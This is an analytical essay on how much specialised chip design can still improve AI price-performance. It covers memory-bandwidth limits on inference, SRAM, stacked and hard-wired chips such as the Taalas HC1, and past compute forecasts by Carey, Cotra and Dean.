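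Memory bandwidth has grown faster in the latest chips. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), it rose from 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) on the H100 to about 8 on the B200 and 22 on Rubin, a 6.6-fold increase in about four years. Some of this increase came from adding more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Rubin has eight stacks, compared with five on the H100.

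The extra memory is expensive. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the equivalent price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025. HBM gets harder to make as the stacks get taller. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

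Buyers of whole systems still get more bandwidth for their money, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in bandwidth alone. Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth of a GB200 but costs 1.9 times as much per hour, by Ibarra and colleagues' estimates, so it provides about 1.4 times the bandwidth per dollar. The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown much faster, by 4.1 times a year according to Epoch AI, but mainly because companies bought more chips.

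### The speed limit on writing one token

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses, so one user's speed has a simple upper limit:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 8 billion weights, which take up 8 GB when stored in one byte each. A chip must read all 8 GB to generate each token. A B200 can read 8,000 GB per second, so it can generate at most 1,000 tokens per second for one user. Reading the weights takes a millisecond per token, while the arithmetic, 16 billion operations, takes the B200 less than 4 millionths of a second at its peak rate.

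| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | Limit for one user of Llama 3.1 8B (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 1,980 | 590 | 420 |
| B200 | 8 | 4,500 | 560 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 22 | 17,500 | 800 | 2,750 |

Storing the weights in 4 bits would double the limits in the last column, so shorter numbers help even when they don't speed up the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model also has a higher limit than a dense model of the same size, because the chip reads only the experts that each token uses. Software can partly get around the limit by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

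A chip serving many users together can read the weights once per step for all of them, but it has to read each user's stored context separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, a context of 1,500 tokens takes about 0.2 GB at 16 bits. With 100 users, the B200 reads 8 GB of weights and 20 GB of context for every step, which takes 3.5 milliseconds. This raises the total limit from 1,000 to about 29,000 tokens per second, or 290 per user. Adding more users can't raise the total above roughly 40,000, because by then the chip spends nearly all its time reading contexts.

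Memory bandwidth hardly limits training. The model already has the whole text, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once with the same weights. Reading a user's prompt works the same way. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation when it writes an answer as when it reads a prompt. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that bandwidth will matter even more as reasoning models spread, because they write long chains of thought before they answer.

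### Keeping the weights in on-chip memory

The most direct way to raise the limit is to store the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Reading a number from outside memory takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading it from the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip can't hold much of it.

Groq and Cerebras built their chips around this idea. Groq's first chip has about 230 MB of SRAM, so Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 35 chips at one byte per weight. Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single chip made from most of a silicon wafer. Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, describes it as 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 GB of memory. At launch, Cerebras's service generated 1,800 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B and 450 with the 70-billion-parameter version. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model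 takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least four wafers.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives more recent speeds for the 8-billion-parameter model of about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras and 600 on Groq. Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) gives 594 for the B200. Groq therefore no longer leads GPUs on this model, and Cerebras is about 3.4 times as fast as the B200 but uses far more silicon. These speeds are for one user, and tests of a public service don't measure how many others were sharing the hardware, so they can't establish whether either system produces tokens more cheaply.

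SRAM-only chips mainly sacrifice memory capacity. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, a competitor of Cerebras and Groq, call these designs "insufficient" because language models soon outgrew them, and note that both companies later had to add external memory. Other companies now use such chips for part of the work of running a model. Sacra's *AMD as inference systems integrator* describes a system in which Amazon's Trainium reads the prompt and a Cerebras chip writes the answer. Nvidia took over Groq in a deal worth $20 billion.

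SRAM can be rewritten as often as necessary, so these chips can train models. Their advantage is much smaller there, because training uses each weight many times after reading it.

### Stacking memory and logic

Designers can also leave the weights in DRAM, the dense memory used in HBM, and shorten the path to the arithmetic circuits. In today's packages, data from the memory stack enters the processor through the processor's edges, which have limited room for wires. Placing memory directly above or below the processor allows connections across its whole surface.

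HBM4, the generation used with Rubin, is a step towards this. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) reports that the bottom die of each stack is now made with a logic process, so designers can put computing circuits on it. Ma and Patterson estimate that doing so would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three but leave bandwidth unchanged, because the connection to the memory dies stays the same. A custom stack with more connections could also raise bandwidth. Ma and Patterson estimate that designs with logic close to memory provide two to five times the standard bandwidth per watt.

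Putting processors inside the memory dies could provide 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt. But each processor could access only 32 to 64 MB of memory, so programmers would have to split the model into pieces of that size that rarely exchange data. Circuits made in a memory process are also slower and use more power. Ma and Patterson say that in their experience such chips have been too hard to program for language models in data centres.

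These estimates are for types of hardware, and they don't include batch sizes or generation speeds on a named model. Heat is the main obstacle to stacking, because a stack has less surface for cooling than the same dies side by side. A designer can keep the logic cool by running it slowly, which is acceptable for generating answers but would waste much of the chip's potential in training.

A stack of high-bandwidth flash, which uses the type of memory found in solid-state drives, would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4 with the same bandwidth. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in two flash stacks instead of 21 HBM4 stacks, but the two flash stacks would supply only a tenth of the bandwidth of the 21 HBM4 stacks. Flash also wears out when it is rewritten, so it suits running a finished model, whose weights are fixed, but not training, which changes the weights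 at every step.

### Fixing the architecture

Etched's Sohu chip can run only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the flow of data through a transformer is built into the chip's circuits, but the weights are still handled as data. The chip can therefore switch from one transformer to another.

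A transformer-only chip still has to read the weights from memory for every token, so its speed limit for a single user is the same as that of a GPU with equal memory bandwidth. Any large gain has to come from reading prompts or serving big batches, where arithmetic limits speed. For that work, Dally's energy figures suggest that removing all instruction overhead from a GPU with matrix units would gain only a factor of about 1.3. A transformer-only chip could do better by using the space it saves for more multipliers, or by keeping its multipliers busy more of the time.

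Liu and colleagues report that chips from Groq, Cerebras and Etched, as a group, are 4 to 20 times more energy efficient than more general processors. They give no separate speed, batch size or silicon area for Etched's chip, Sohu, so the range is not evidence that fixing the model architecture in hardware brings a gain of that size by itself.

Sohu would lose much of its value if model developers moved away from the transformer. Some have already done so in part. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, for example, combine transformer layers with another type called Mamba. Sohu is also an inference chip, so it would not help with training even if transformers remained dominant.

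### Building the weights into the chip

A finished model's weights never change, so a chip that runs only that model doesn't need to read them from rewritable memory. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, is permanently wired to run Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas keeps the details secret, so The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) gives only a partial account of how the chip works. The HC1 stores the weights in read-only memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. The company says a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Ordinary SRAM beside the read-only memory holds users' contexts and small adjustments to the model.

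| System | Where it keeps the weights | Silicon needed for Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | HBM | one GPU (two dies) and its memory | 594 |
| Groq | SRAM | at least 35 chips | about 600 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | one wafer (46,225 mm²) | about 2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | the circuits | one chip (815 mm²) | about 17,000 |

Taalas tested its own chip and the B200, and took the speeds of Groq and Cerebras from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The tests used 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Taalas offers a public demonstration, so its chip's speed is easy to check.

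The B200 result was probably fair for a single user. Its speed of 594 tokens per second is more than 16-bit weights would normally allow (about 500) and 59% of the limit for 8-bit weights. However, the HC1's weights are much shorter. Bajic, who heads Taalas, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. He says the company's next generation will use standard 4-bit numbers. With 4-bit weights, a Rubin GPU's limit would be 5,500 tokens per second, about a third of the HC1's speed.

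The advantage also shrinks when the GPU serves many users. According to The Next Platform, the HC1 doesn't need to process queries in batches. If it serves one user at a time, its total output is the same as its speed for that user, 17,000 tokens per second. A B200 serving 100 users could produce at most 29,000 tokens per second in total, or about 14,000 if it reached half that limit. So the two chips could have similar total output, although each of the GPU's users would wait more than a hundred times as long for each token.

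The HC1 would still use less energy. A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts, or 250 per card, while a B200 can draw 1,000 watts without counting the rest of its server. By these figures, the HC1 generates two to five times as many tokens per joule as a well-utilised B200. This is far smaller than its 29-fold lead in speed, but large for a chip made on an older process. The HC1 could be more efficient if it can overlap the work of several users. Bajic claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build as current ones. This is partly plausible because the system needs no HBM, but removing HBM, which makes up 63% of spending, would by itself cut costs only by a factor of 2.7.

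Capacity limits hard-wired chips too. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights and the next generation should hold 20 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 of those next-generation chips. Hard-wiring a mixture-of-experts model also requires circuits for every expert, even though each token uses only some of them.

### Academic designs

Liu and colleagues designed a hard-wired system for GPT-oss 120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Its weights have 4 bits, so each can take only 16 values. A neuron in this model has 2,880 inputs, and many of them share the same weight. If two inputs both have the weight 3, the chip can add them and then multiply the sum by 3. The design has one group of adders for each of the 16 values and needs only 16 multiplications per neuron instead of 2,880. The weights exist only as the wiring that connects each input to the group for its weight.

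This also makes the chips cheaper to prepare for production. Factories print each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil, and a full set costs around $30 million at 5 nm. The design needs 16 different chips, but since they differ only in their upper wiring, they can share 60 of their 70 masks. That lowers the cost of masks from $480 million to $65 million.

In simulation, the 16 chips have a total area of 13,232 mm² and generate 249,960 tokens per second. Liu and colleagues report that this is 5,555 times the speed of one H100, which they put at 45 tokens per second. But they are comparing 16 chips with one, and the simulated system divides its output among 216 users, so each gets about 1,160 tokens per second. That is 26 times the H100's speed, and even this lead depends on a very low figure for the H100. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion weights per token, or 2.5 to 5 GB depending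 on how many are stored in longer formats, so an H100's bandwidth should allow 670 to 1,340 tokens per second for a single user.

The comparison with Cerebras has a similar flaw. Liu and colleagues measured 2,940 tokens per second through Cerebras's public service, the speed one customer receives, and then divided the simulated system's total output for all 216 users by that speed. For a single user, the Cerebras system was faster.

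Other designs are at an earlier stage. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a cartridge for each model, like those of old game consoles, and estimates that copying the weights from a cartridge would cost a thief 25 times as much as copying them from software. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a designer could represent fixed weights by the shape or material of a device instead of storing them in anything like a memory. This might make the weights denser and faster to use. These proposals suggest that hard-wiring has not reached its limit, but they don't show how much more it could improve performance.

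### How long a hard-wired chip must serve

A GPU can run next year's model, while a hard-wired chip becomes worthless when its model does. It therefore has to repay its whole cost while people still want that model:

**months to repay = cost of design and chips ÷ monthly cost of the GPUs they replace**

Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $186 million for designing and building eight of their systems. New weights for the same architecture would cost $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million is for masks. They put the cost of 10,000 H100s at $530 million over three years, including electricity, which is about $1,470 per GPU per month. (Electricity for the hard-wired systems is only $190,000 over three years, so the calculation leaves it out.)

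The answer depends mostly on how many tokens per second an H100 can generate. The figure of 45 is far too low for a GPU that serves many users. A batch of 64 queries uses nearly all of the model's experts, so the H100 reads about 60 GB per step. At 56 steps per second and 64 tokens per step, its limit is about 3,600 tokens per second before counting the users' contexts, so 2,000 is a reasonable assumption. The last column of the table assumes the company needs ten times as many tokens and the cost of everything except the masks grows in proportion.

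| Tokens per second per H100 | H100s replaced | Their monthly cost | Months to repay the first chips | Months to repay new weights | The same at ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (Liu and colleagues) | 44,400 | $65 million | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 450 (assumed) | 4,440 | $6.5 million | 28 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 (assumed) | 1,000 | $1.5 million | 126 | 30 | 7.5 |

With the more realistic H100 in the bottom row, the first chips would take more than ten years to repay their cost. New weights would repay theirs in two and a half years, or in seven and a half months at ten times the volume. That volume is 20 million tokens per second, or 1.7 trillion a day, all from one model. Comparing against newer GPUs, which generate more tokens per dollar, would lengthen all of these times.

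The wait for the chips shortens the time they can be useful. Taalas says it can turn a finished model into working cards in two months, because only two of the chip's metal layers have to change. If a model is useful for a year, its chips have ten months to earn back their cost. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* notes that new models now arrive almost monthly. The Next Platform is more optimistic, arguing that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to the models they have.

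Taalas's design may be much cheaper to adapt. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as a customised chip in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, a developer that spent $1 billion on training would pay about $10 million for customised chips. If this bought enough chips to replace the 1,000 H100s in the bottom row, the developer would recover the cost in about seven months. The ratio comes from the seller, though, and doesn't specify how many chips the price includes. Design costs may fall further as AI takes over more of the work, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*.

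AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, so it evidently considers the idea worth pursuing. It plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs instead of replacing them (AMD, 2026). A company could then hard-wire a model it expects to serve in huge volumes for a year or more, and run everything else on GPUs.

### Training, inference and delay

A forecast of training compute should leave out hard-wired chips, because training changes the weights at every step. It should also leave out transformer-only inference chips and high-bandwidth flash. More memory bandwidth does help with some training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing those answers is as memory-bound as writing answers for users. SRAM and stacked memory could therefore speed up that part of training, but a hard-wired chip would be out of date after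 the first weight update.

Stacking memory and logic should lower the cost of serving nearly any model, mainly by saving power. Hard-wiring a model into a chip can lower it much more, but only for a few very popular models. Even then, if GPUs still process the prompts, the saving applies mostly to generating answers. If generating answers accounts for half of a company's inference costs and a new chip makes it ten times cheaper, the company's total inference cost falls by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

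On-chip memory has so far mainly reduced delay. Cerebras's customers get their answers sooner, but the published speeds don't show that the tokens cost less to produce, and the HC1's 29-fold advantage over the B200 is also in response speed. Shorter delays add little or nothing to the computation a dollar buys, so they don't belong in a price-performance forecast. They could help an AI agent finish a long task much sooner, because the agent has to write its tokens one after another, and no number of additional GPUs would make a single chain of thought 29 times faster.

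## How compute forecasts have treated specialised hardware

Forecasters of AI compute have rarely examined each source of gains from chip design separately. Most have either extended a trend that already includes better chip design or left specialised hardware out, and only a few have estimated how much it adds. For a fixed number format, price-performance has grown by roughly a third a year since 2019, which is about the rate Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020. There is no sign of the thousandfold gain that Ryan Carey allowed for in 2018.

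### A thousandfold allowance

In 2018, OpenAI attributed the tenfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest AI experiments partly to custom hardware. It thought this growth could well continue for several more years, partly because start-ups were promising chips that would do substantially more operations per watt. It expected that cost would eventually limit how many chips a company could run in parallel and that physics would limit each chip's efficiency, but it did not estimate how much more efficient chips could become.

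In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute for the largest AI experiments. That compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold every 0.97 years. According to the research project AI Impacts, the price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter of a century, but only every 10 to 16 years more recently. Assuming a tenfold price fall every 4 or 12 years, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.39 or 1.13 years, respectively. At those rates, the cost would rise from about $10 million for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years.

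Specialised hardware could postpone that point. Carey supposed that it made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual fall in price. The cost would then have to rise by three more factors of ten to reach the same limit:

**3 × 1.13 = 3.4 extra years, or 3 × 1.39 = 4.2 extra years**

The same reasoning works for a gain of any size:

**extra years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth in cost)**

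Carey's two cases correspond to costs growing 7.7-fold and 5.2-fold a year. Costs now grow more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the same gain would add more time before spending reaches its limit. A thousandfold gain would add 5.5 years, a tenfold gain 1.8 years and a twofold gain less than seven months. The formula assumes that the whole gain arrives before spending reaches that limit, and that companies don't respond to cheaper computation by scaling up faster.

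Carey's footnotes contain a small error. They use 0.97 as the number of tenfold rises in compute per year, but it is the number of years compute takes to rise tenfold. With the correction, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and a thousandfold gain adds 3.2 to 3.8 years instead of 3.4 to 4.2.

The choice of 1,000 had a larger effect on the result. The figure was a supposition, not a prediction, and Carey gave no reason for it. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and the upper figure adds six years of government spending to the full 4.2 years from specialised hardware.

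CSET later reported a gap of about this size between AI chips and CPUs, but Carey did not start from a CPU. The $10 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero drew partly on the price of renting TPUs, so the allowance means a further thousandfold improvement over a chip that already had matrix units. The price trend, however, came from general-purpose chips, as a 2019 response, *On AI and Compute*, led its author to acknowledge in a discussion with readers. It was therefore reasonable to add something for AI chips, which could be expected to improve faster than the trend for a while.

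### What later forecasts assumed

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI that could transform the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim's 2021 series, sets out its hardware assumptions. The operations a dollar buys double every 2.5 years, then level off by 2100 after a total rise of a millionfold. Cotra also explained how a rise of about 144-fold could come about in the first 20 years:

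**3 (transistors) × 6 (chip design) × 2 × 2 × 2 (cheaper chips) = 144**

The factor of 6 covers design choices specific to deep learning, such as using numbers with fewer bits and faster links between chips. Spread over 20 years, it adds only about 9% a year. The three factors of 2 come from slower progress. If new designs appear less often, chipmakers can spread their research costs over more sales, buyers can use each chip for longer, and mass production can bring costs down further. Cotra called these estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change them.

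Heim's series borrows a distinction between a fast lane, for applications with enough demand to justify their own chips, and a slow lane, for everything that has to use general-purpose processors. AI attracts enough spending for the fast lane, but it has no single fixed function like the one a Bitcoin chip repeats. Heim expected orders of magnitude of further progress if the field settled on one architecture, but wasn't sure that it would. The series doesn't give its own figure for the gain from specialisation.

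In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu projected GPU performance from the physical limits of transistors and left specialised hardware for later work. When a reader asked about CSET's claim of gains in the thousands, Hobbhahn replied that a thousandfold gain was plausible from CPUs to GPUs but not from GPUs to TPUs, and that some parts of AI training already seemed close to their limits. Hobbhahn added that he was uncertain rather than sceptical, and that the remaining gain could be very high or very low.

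Brian Chau was more definite in a 2023 essay on diminishing returns. Chau compared running neural networks on unspecialised hardware and software to using a nuclear power plant to light a giant torch, shining the torch on solar panels and sending the public the electricity from the panels. Removing the torch saves an enormous amount of energy, but that saving can be made only once. Chau applied this mainly to low-level software, where code written by hand for a particular chip is far faster than code a compiler generates, but the difference between a good programmer and a very good one is small. From this and similar arguments, Chau concluded that the methods behind recent progress had stagnated or would do so within ten years.

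More recent forecasts mostly extend a trend. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, multiplies two growth rates instead of using chip prices. Performance per area of silicon grows 1.35-fold a year and the area produced grows 1.65-fold, which together give about 2.25-fold. The first rate comes from Epoch AI's historical data, so it already includes past design gains. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as the B200, with a factor of 1.7 from a better process, 1.2 from a larger die and only 1.1 from everything else.

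In Dean's forecast, AI companies automate chip design in 2027 and produce a wave of specialised inference chips. These raise the average performance per area of that year's chips from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a gain of 9%. Dean kept the gain small because further improvements were getting harder to achieve and because the companies would use most of their automated research for other things.

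Epoch AI has used both a trend and a cap. *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI could affect the economy, starts with 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar of hardware and caps this at 10²³, based on the energy that computation needs. Users can change the cap, which covers transistors and design together. Price-performance growing 49% a year would take 29 years to reach it, so the cap has little effect on forecasts for the next decade unless hardware research speeds up a great deal.

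| Forecast | How it treats design gains | Growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Part of the trend, with no number | Not given |
| Carey, 2018 | Separate allowance of 1,000× | 21% or 78% a year, plus the allowance |
| Cotra, 2020 | 6× over 20 years, under a cap of 10⁶ on all hardware gains | 32% a year at first |
| Heim, 2021 | Orders of magnitude if AI settles on one architecture | Not given |
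| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | Left out | Not given |
| Chau, 2023 | Mostly used up, with no number | Not given |
| Dean, 2025 | Part of the trend, plus 9% for inference chips | About 40% a year |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Under a cap of 10⁵ on all hardware gains | Depends on research spending |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Part of the trend | 49% a year since 2023 |

### The record since 2018

The growth rate depends heavily on whether the number format stays the same. The next table compares leading chips and systems. "16 to 4 bits" means that the older chip uses 16-bit numbers and the newer one 4-bit numbers.

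| Comparison | Period | Format | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per dollar | 2019–2025 | 16 bits | 5.2× | 32% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per watt | 2019–2025 | 16 bits | 5.8× | 34% |
| V100 to B300, per watt | 2018–2025 | 16 bits | 4.9× | 26% |
| V100 to B300, per watt | 2018–2025 | 16 to 4 bits | 31× | 63% |
| P100 to GB300, per dollar | 2016–2025 | 16 bits | 25× | 43% |
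| P100 to GB300, per dollar | 2016–2025 | 16 to 4 bits | 150× | 74% |

The supercomputer rows use *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which found that the speed of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold. This implies that performance per dollar of hardware grew 32% a year. The V100 was Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU in 2018, and its comparison with the B300 uses rated power. The last two rows convert Epoch AI's finding that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 when each operation is weighted by its number of bits.

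Most of that 37-fold gain came early. According to Epoch AI's figures, the 2020 A100, at the price buyers paid in 2023, was about ten times as cost-effective as the 2016 P100. The 2025 GB300 was only 3.7 times as cost-effective as the A100, or 2.5 times at 16 bits. Nvidia introduced matrix units between the P100 and the A100, so the record looks much more like one large jump followed by slower growth than a steady trend.

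Longer series can hide this jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 41% a year from 2007 to 2025, and the 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31%. They criticise Huang's law for mixing number formats, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. But their own series also mix formats to some extent. They use the 32-bit speed for GPUs made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, and count Nvidia's 19-bit TF32 format as 32-bit. Both growth rates therefore include one-off gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. In an introduction to its hardware database, Epoch AI puts the growth in GPUs' raw operations per second at only about 20% a year before these improvements.

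The recent growth rate of 49% a year is the slope of a line fitted to quarterly data. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, the performance bought by the average dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because price-performance dipped in between.

Part of the rise also comes from a single number format. The GB300 is six times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit, rather than the four times expected from the number of bits, which raises its score by half. Without this extra speed, the GB300 would be slightly less cost-effective than the older GB200. The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025, so removing the extra speed lowers growth over the whole period from 40% to about 31% a year. The extra speed is real, but it doesn't help buyers who train in 16 bits.

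### Which assumption came closest

Cotra's 32% a year is almost exactly the growth that Pilz and colleagues' data imply for 16-bit systems, and it is close to the 31% that remains of Epoch AI's recent figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also judges that Cotra was close on the price of computation.

The total was right partly for the wrong reasons, though. Cotra expected a factor of 8 from cheaper chips over 20 years, but chips have so far become better rather than cheaper, and the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after adjusting for inflation. Gains in peak performance from number formats have also come faster than expected. The GB300's sixfold advantage at 4 bits equals Cotra's whole 20-year allowance for chip design after only five years. In training, however, the tests on Blackwell GPUs showed much smaller speedups, so much of that allowance is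 still unused when measured by delivered performance.

Carey's allowance of a thousandfold gain from specialised hardware looks far too large. If price-performance at 16 bits grew 32% a year from 2018 to 2025, it rose sevenfold, or about 42-fold if we count 4-bit operations at their peak rate. Carey's slower price trend would have given a 3.8-fold rise without any specialised hardware, which leaves an extra gain of 1.8-fold at 16 bits and 11-fold at 4 bits. Carey's faster trend would have given 56-fold, more than the whole gain even at 4 bits. Some of the thousandfold gain could still arrive, but it would require much larger changes than those of the past seven years.

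Dean's forecast of 40% a year matches the recent rise well if number formats are weighted in proportion to their bits. Dean was too cautious about 2025, expecting the cost of owning an H100's worth of computing power to fall by a factor of 1.6 from 2024. Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2025 offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of those bought in 2024, though Dean's figure includes more than the chip. Dean also expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, and at 8 bits it is nearly nine times as fast.

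Chau's idea that designers can remove waste only once fits the slowdown after the A100. But Chau also wrongly concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing or about to slow. Training compute for frontier language models has kept growing fivefold a year, because companies can buy more chips even when each new chip is a smaller improvement.

Errors about hardware have mattered much less than errors about algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later estimate of 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65, while the difference between hardware growth of 32% and 49% a year compounds to a factor of 1.8.

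### Why one trend may no longer be enough

All of these comparisons use operations per second to measure what a chip can do. In 2026, some researchers argued that this works only while most chips share the same basic design. On a GPU or TPU, faster arithmetic usually came with faster memory and better links between chips, so operations per second could stand in for the other two. Chips that keep their weights in SRAM or build them into the circuits don't follow this pattern. A Groq chip has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it adds nothing to a forecast's total HBM bandwidth, even though it reads its weights faster than a GPU does.

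The researchers proposed a separate projection for each kind of chip, based on what limits that kind. For SRAM chips the limit is how much memory fits on a die, for wafer-sized chips it is partly manufacturing capacity, and for GPUs it is how much of the peak rate software can use. Each projection would also cover how companies deploy the chips, since that affects how much performance the same hardware delivers.

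Memory bandwidth is the best reason for forecasts to limit the gains they expect from specialised chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth a dollar buys in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew only 8% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, those rates would multiply bandwidth per dollar by about 2 and arithmetic per dollar by about 30. A forecaster who applied the arithmetic trend to a memory-bound task, such as writing text for a single user, would greatly overestimate the improvement. Numbers with fewer bits, larger batches and better software can close only part of the gap.

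A single trend is still adequate for training over the next few years. Training depends much more on arithmetic than on memory, and Nvidia's main GPUs accounted for 80% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025. Projecting every design separately would also be hard because few prices are public. Epoch AI's price-performance figures leave out Groq and Cerebras.

A workable compromise is to measure performance in operations for training and in memory bandwidth for generating text, as Dean did. The two measures can give very different results. Dean's hypothetical 2027 inference chip has more than five times the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's best chip in the same forecast, although part of that advantage presumably comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. When performance is measured in operations, the forecast's specialised chips improve the 2027 average by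 only 9%.

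## Working out a cap, and the objections to it

Better design can probably still raise training work per dollar to about 1.8 times that of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPU, and inference work per dollar to about 2.1 times. The plausible range for training is 1.1 to 4 times. These totals are rough because many of the inputs are judgements, but each step is simple enough that forecasters can substitute their own values.

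### The baseline chip

Rubin is a suitable baseline because customers are already buying it in large numbers. Rubin systems brought in about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

NVIDIA lists a dense peak rate (one that doesn't rely on skipping zeros) of 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 4,000 trillion at 16 bits. It lists memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, although Hashrate Index and others report 22 TB/s. The chip is already highly specialised, since its peak rate is almost nine times as high at 4 bits as at 16.

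The baseline also needs a workload, so we assume that Rubin runs well-tuned software, trains in 8 bits, and stores weights in 4 bits when it generates answers. The cap then covers all later gains in delivered performance per dollar that come from design. It excludes gains from better transistors and lower profit margins, which need their own terms in a forecast.

### What is left in each source

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each source of gain. The last two rows multiply the values for sources that speed up the same kind of work.

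| Source | What it speeds up | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | Arithmetic | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Number formats | Arithmetic and memory | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | Arithmetic | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Memory design | Memory | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| **All arithmetic gains** | | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| **All memory gains** | | 1.4 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

**Instruction overhead.** In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally puts the overhead in the GPUs Nvidia now sells at about 11%. Removing all of it would improve performance by a factor of about 1.1, so I use that as the middle value. The high value allows for larger multiplier grids and circuits that stay busy more of the time, since Google's TPU v4 trained up to 1.67 times as fast as an A100, even though the two chips have equally good transistors.

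**Number formats.** The low value is the net gain Cim and colleagues measured when they moved training from 8 bits to 4. The same move doubles Rubin's peak rate, and the middle value lies between the measured gain and that doubling. The high value would require the whole doubling and a further gain below 4 bits. In inference, replacing 4-bit weights with 1.58-bit ternary ones would also cut the memory traffic for weights by a factor of 2.5. Dally is more optimistic. He expects formats to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and points out that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average.

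**Sparsity.** Rubin's advertised 4-bit rate rises from 35,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second when the chip skips zeros. That is a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 advertised for earlier chips. The middle value is based on the assumption that 30% of the arithmetic uses this mode.

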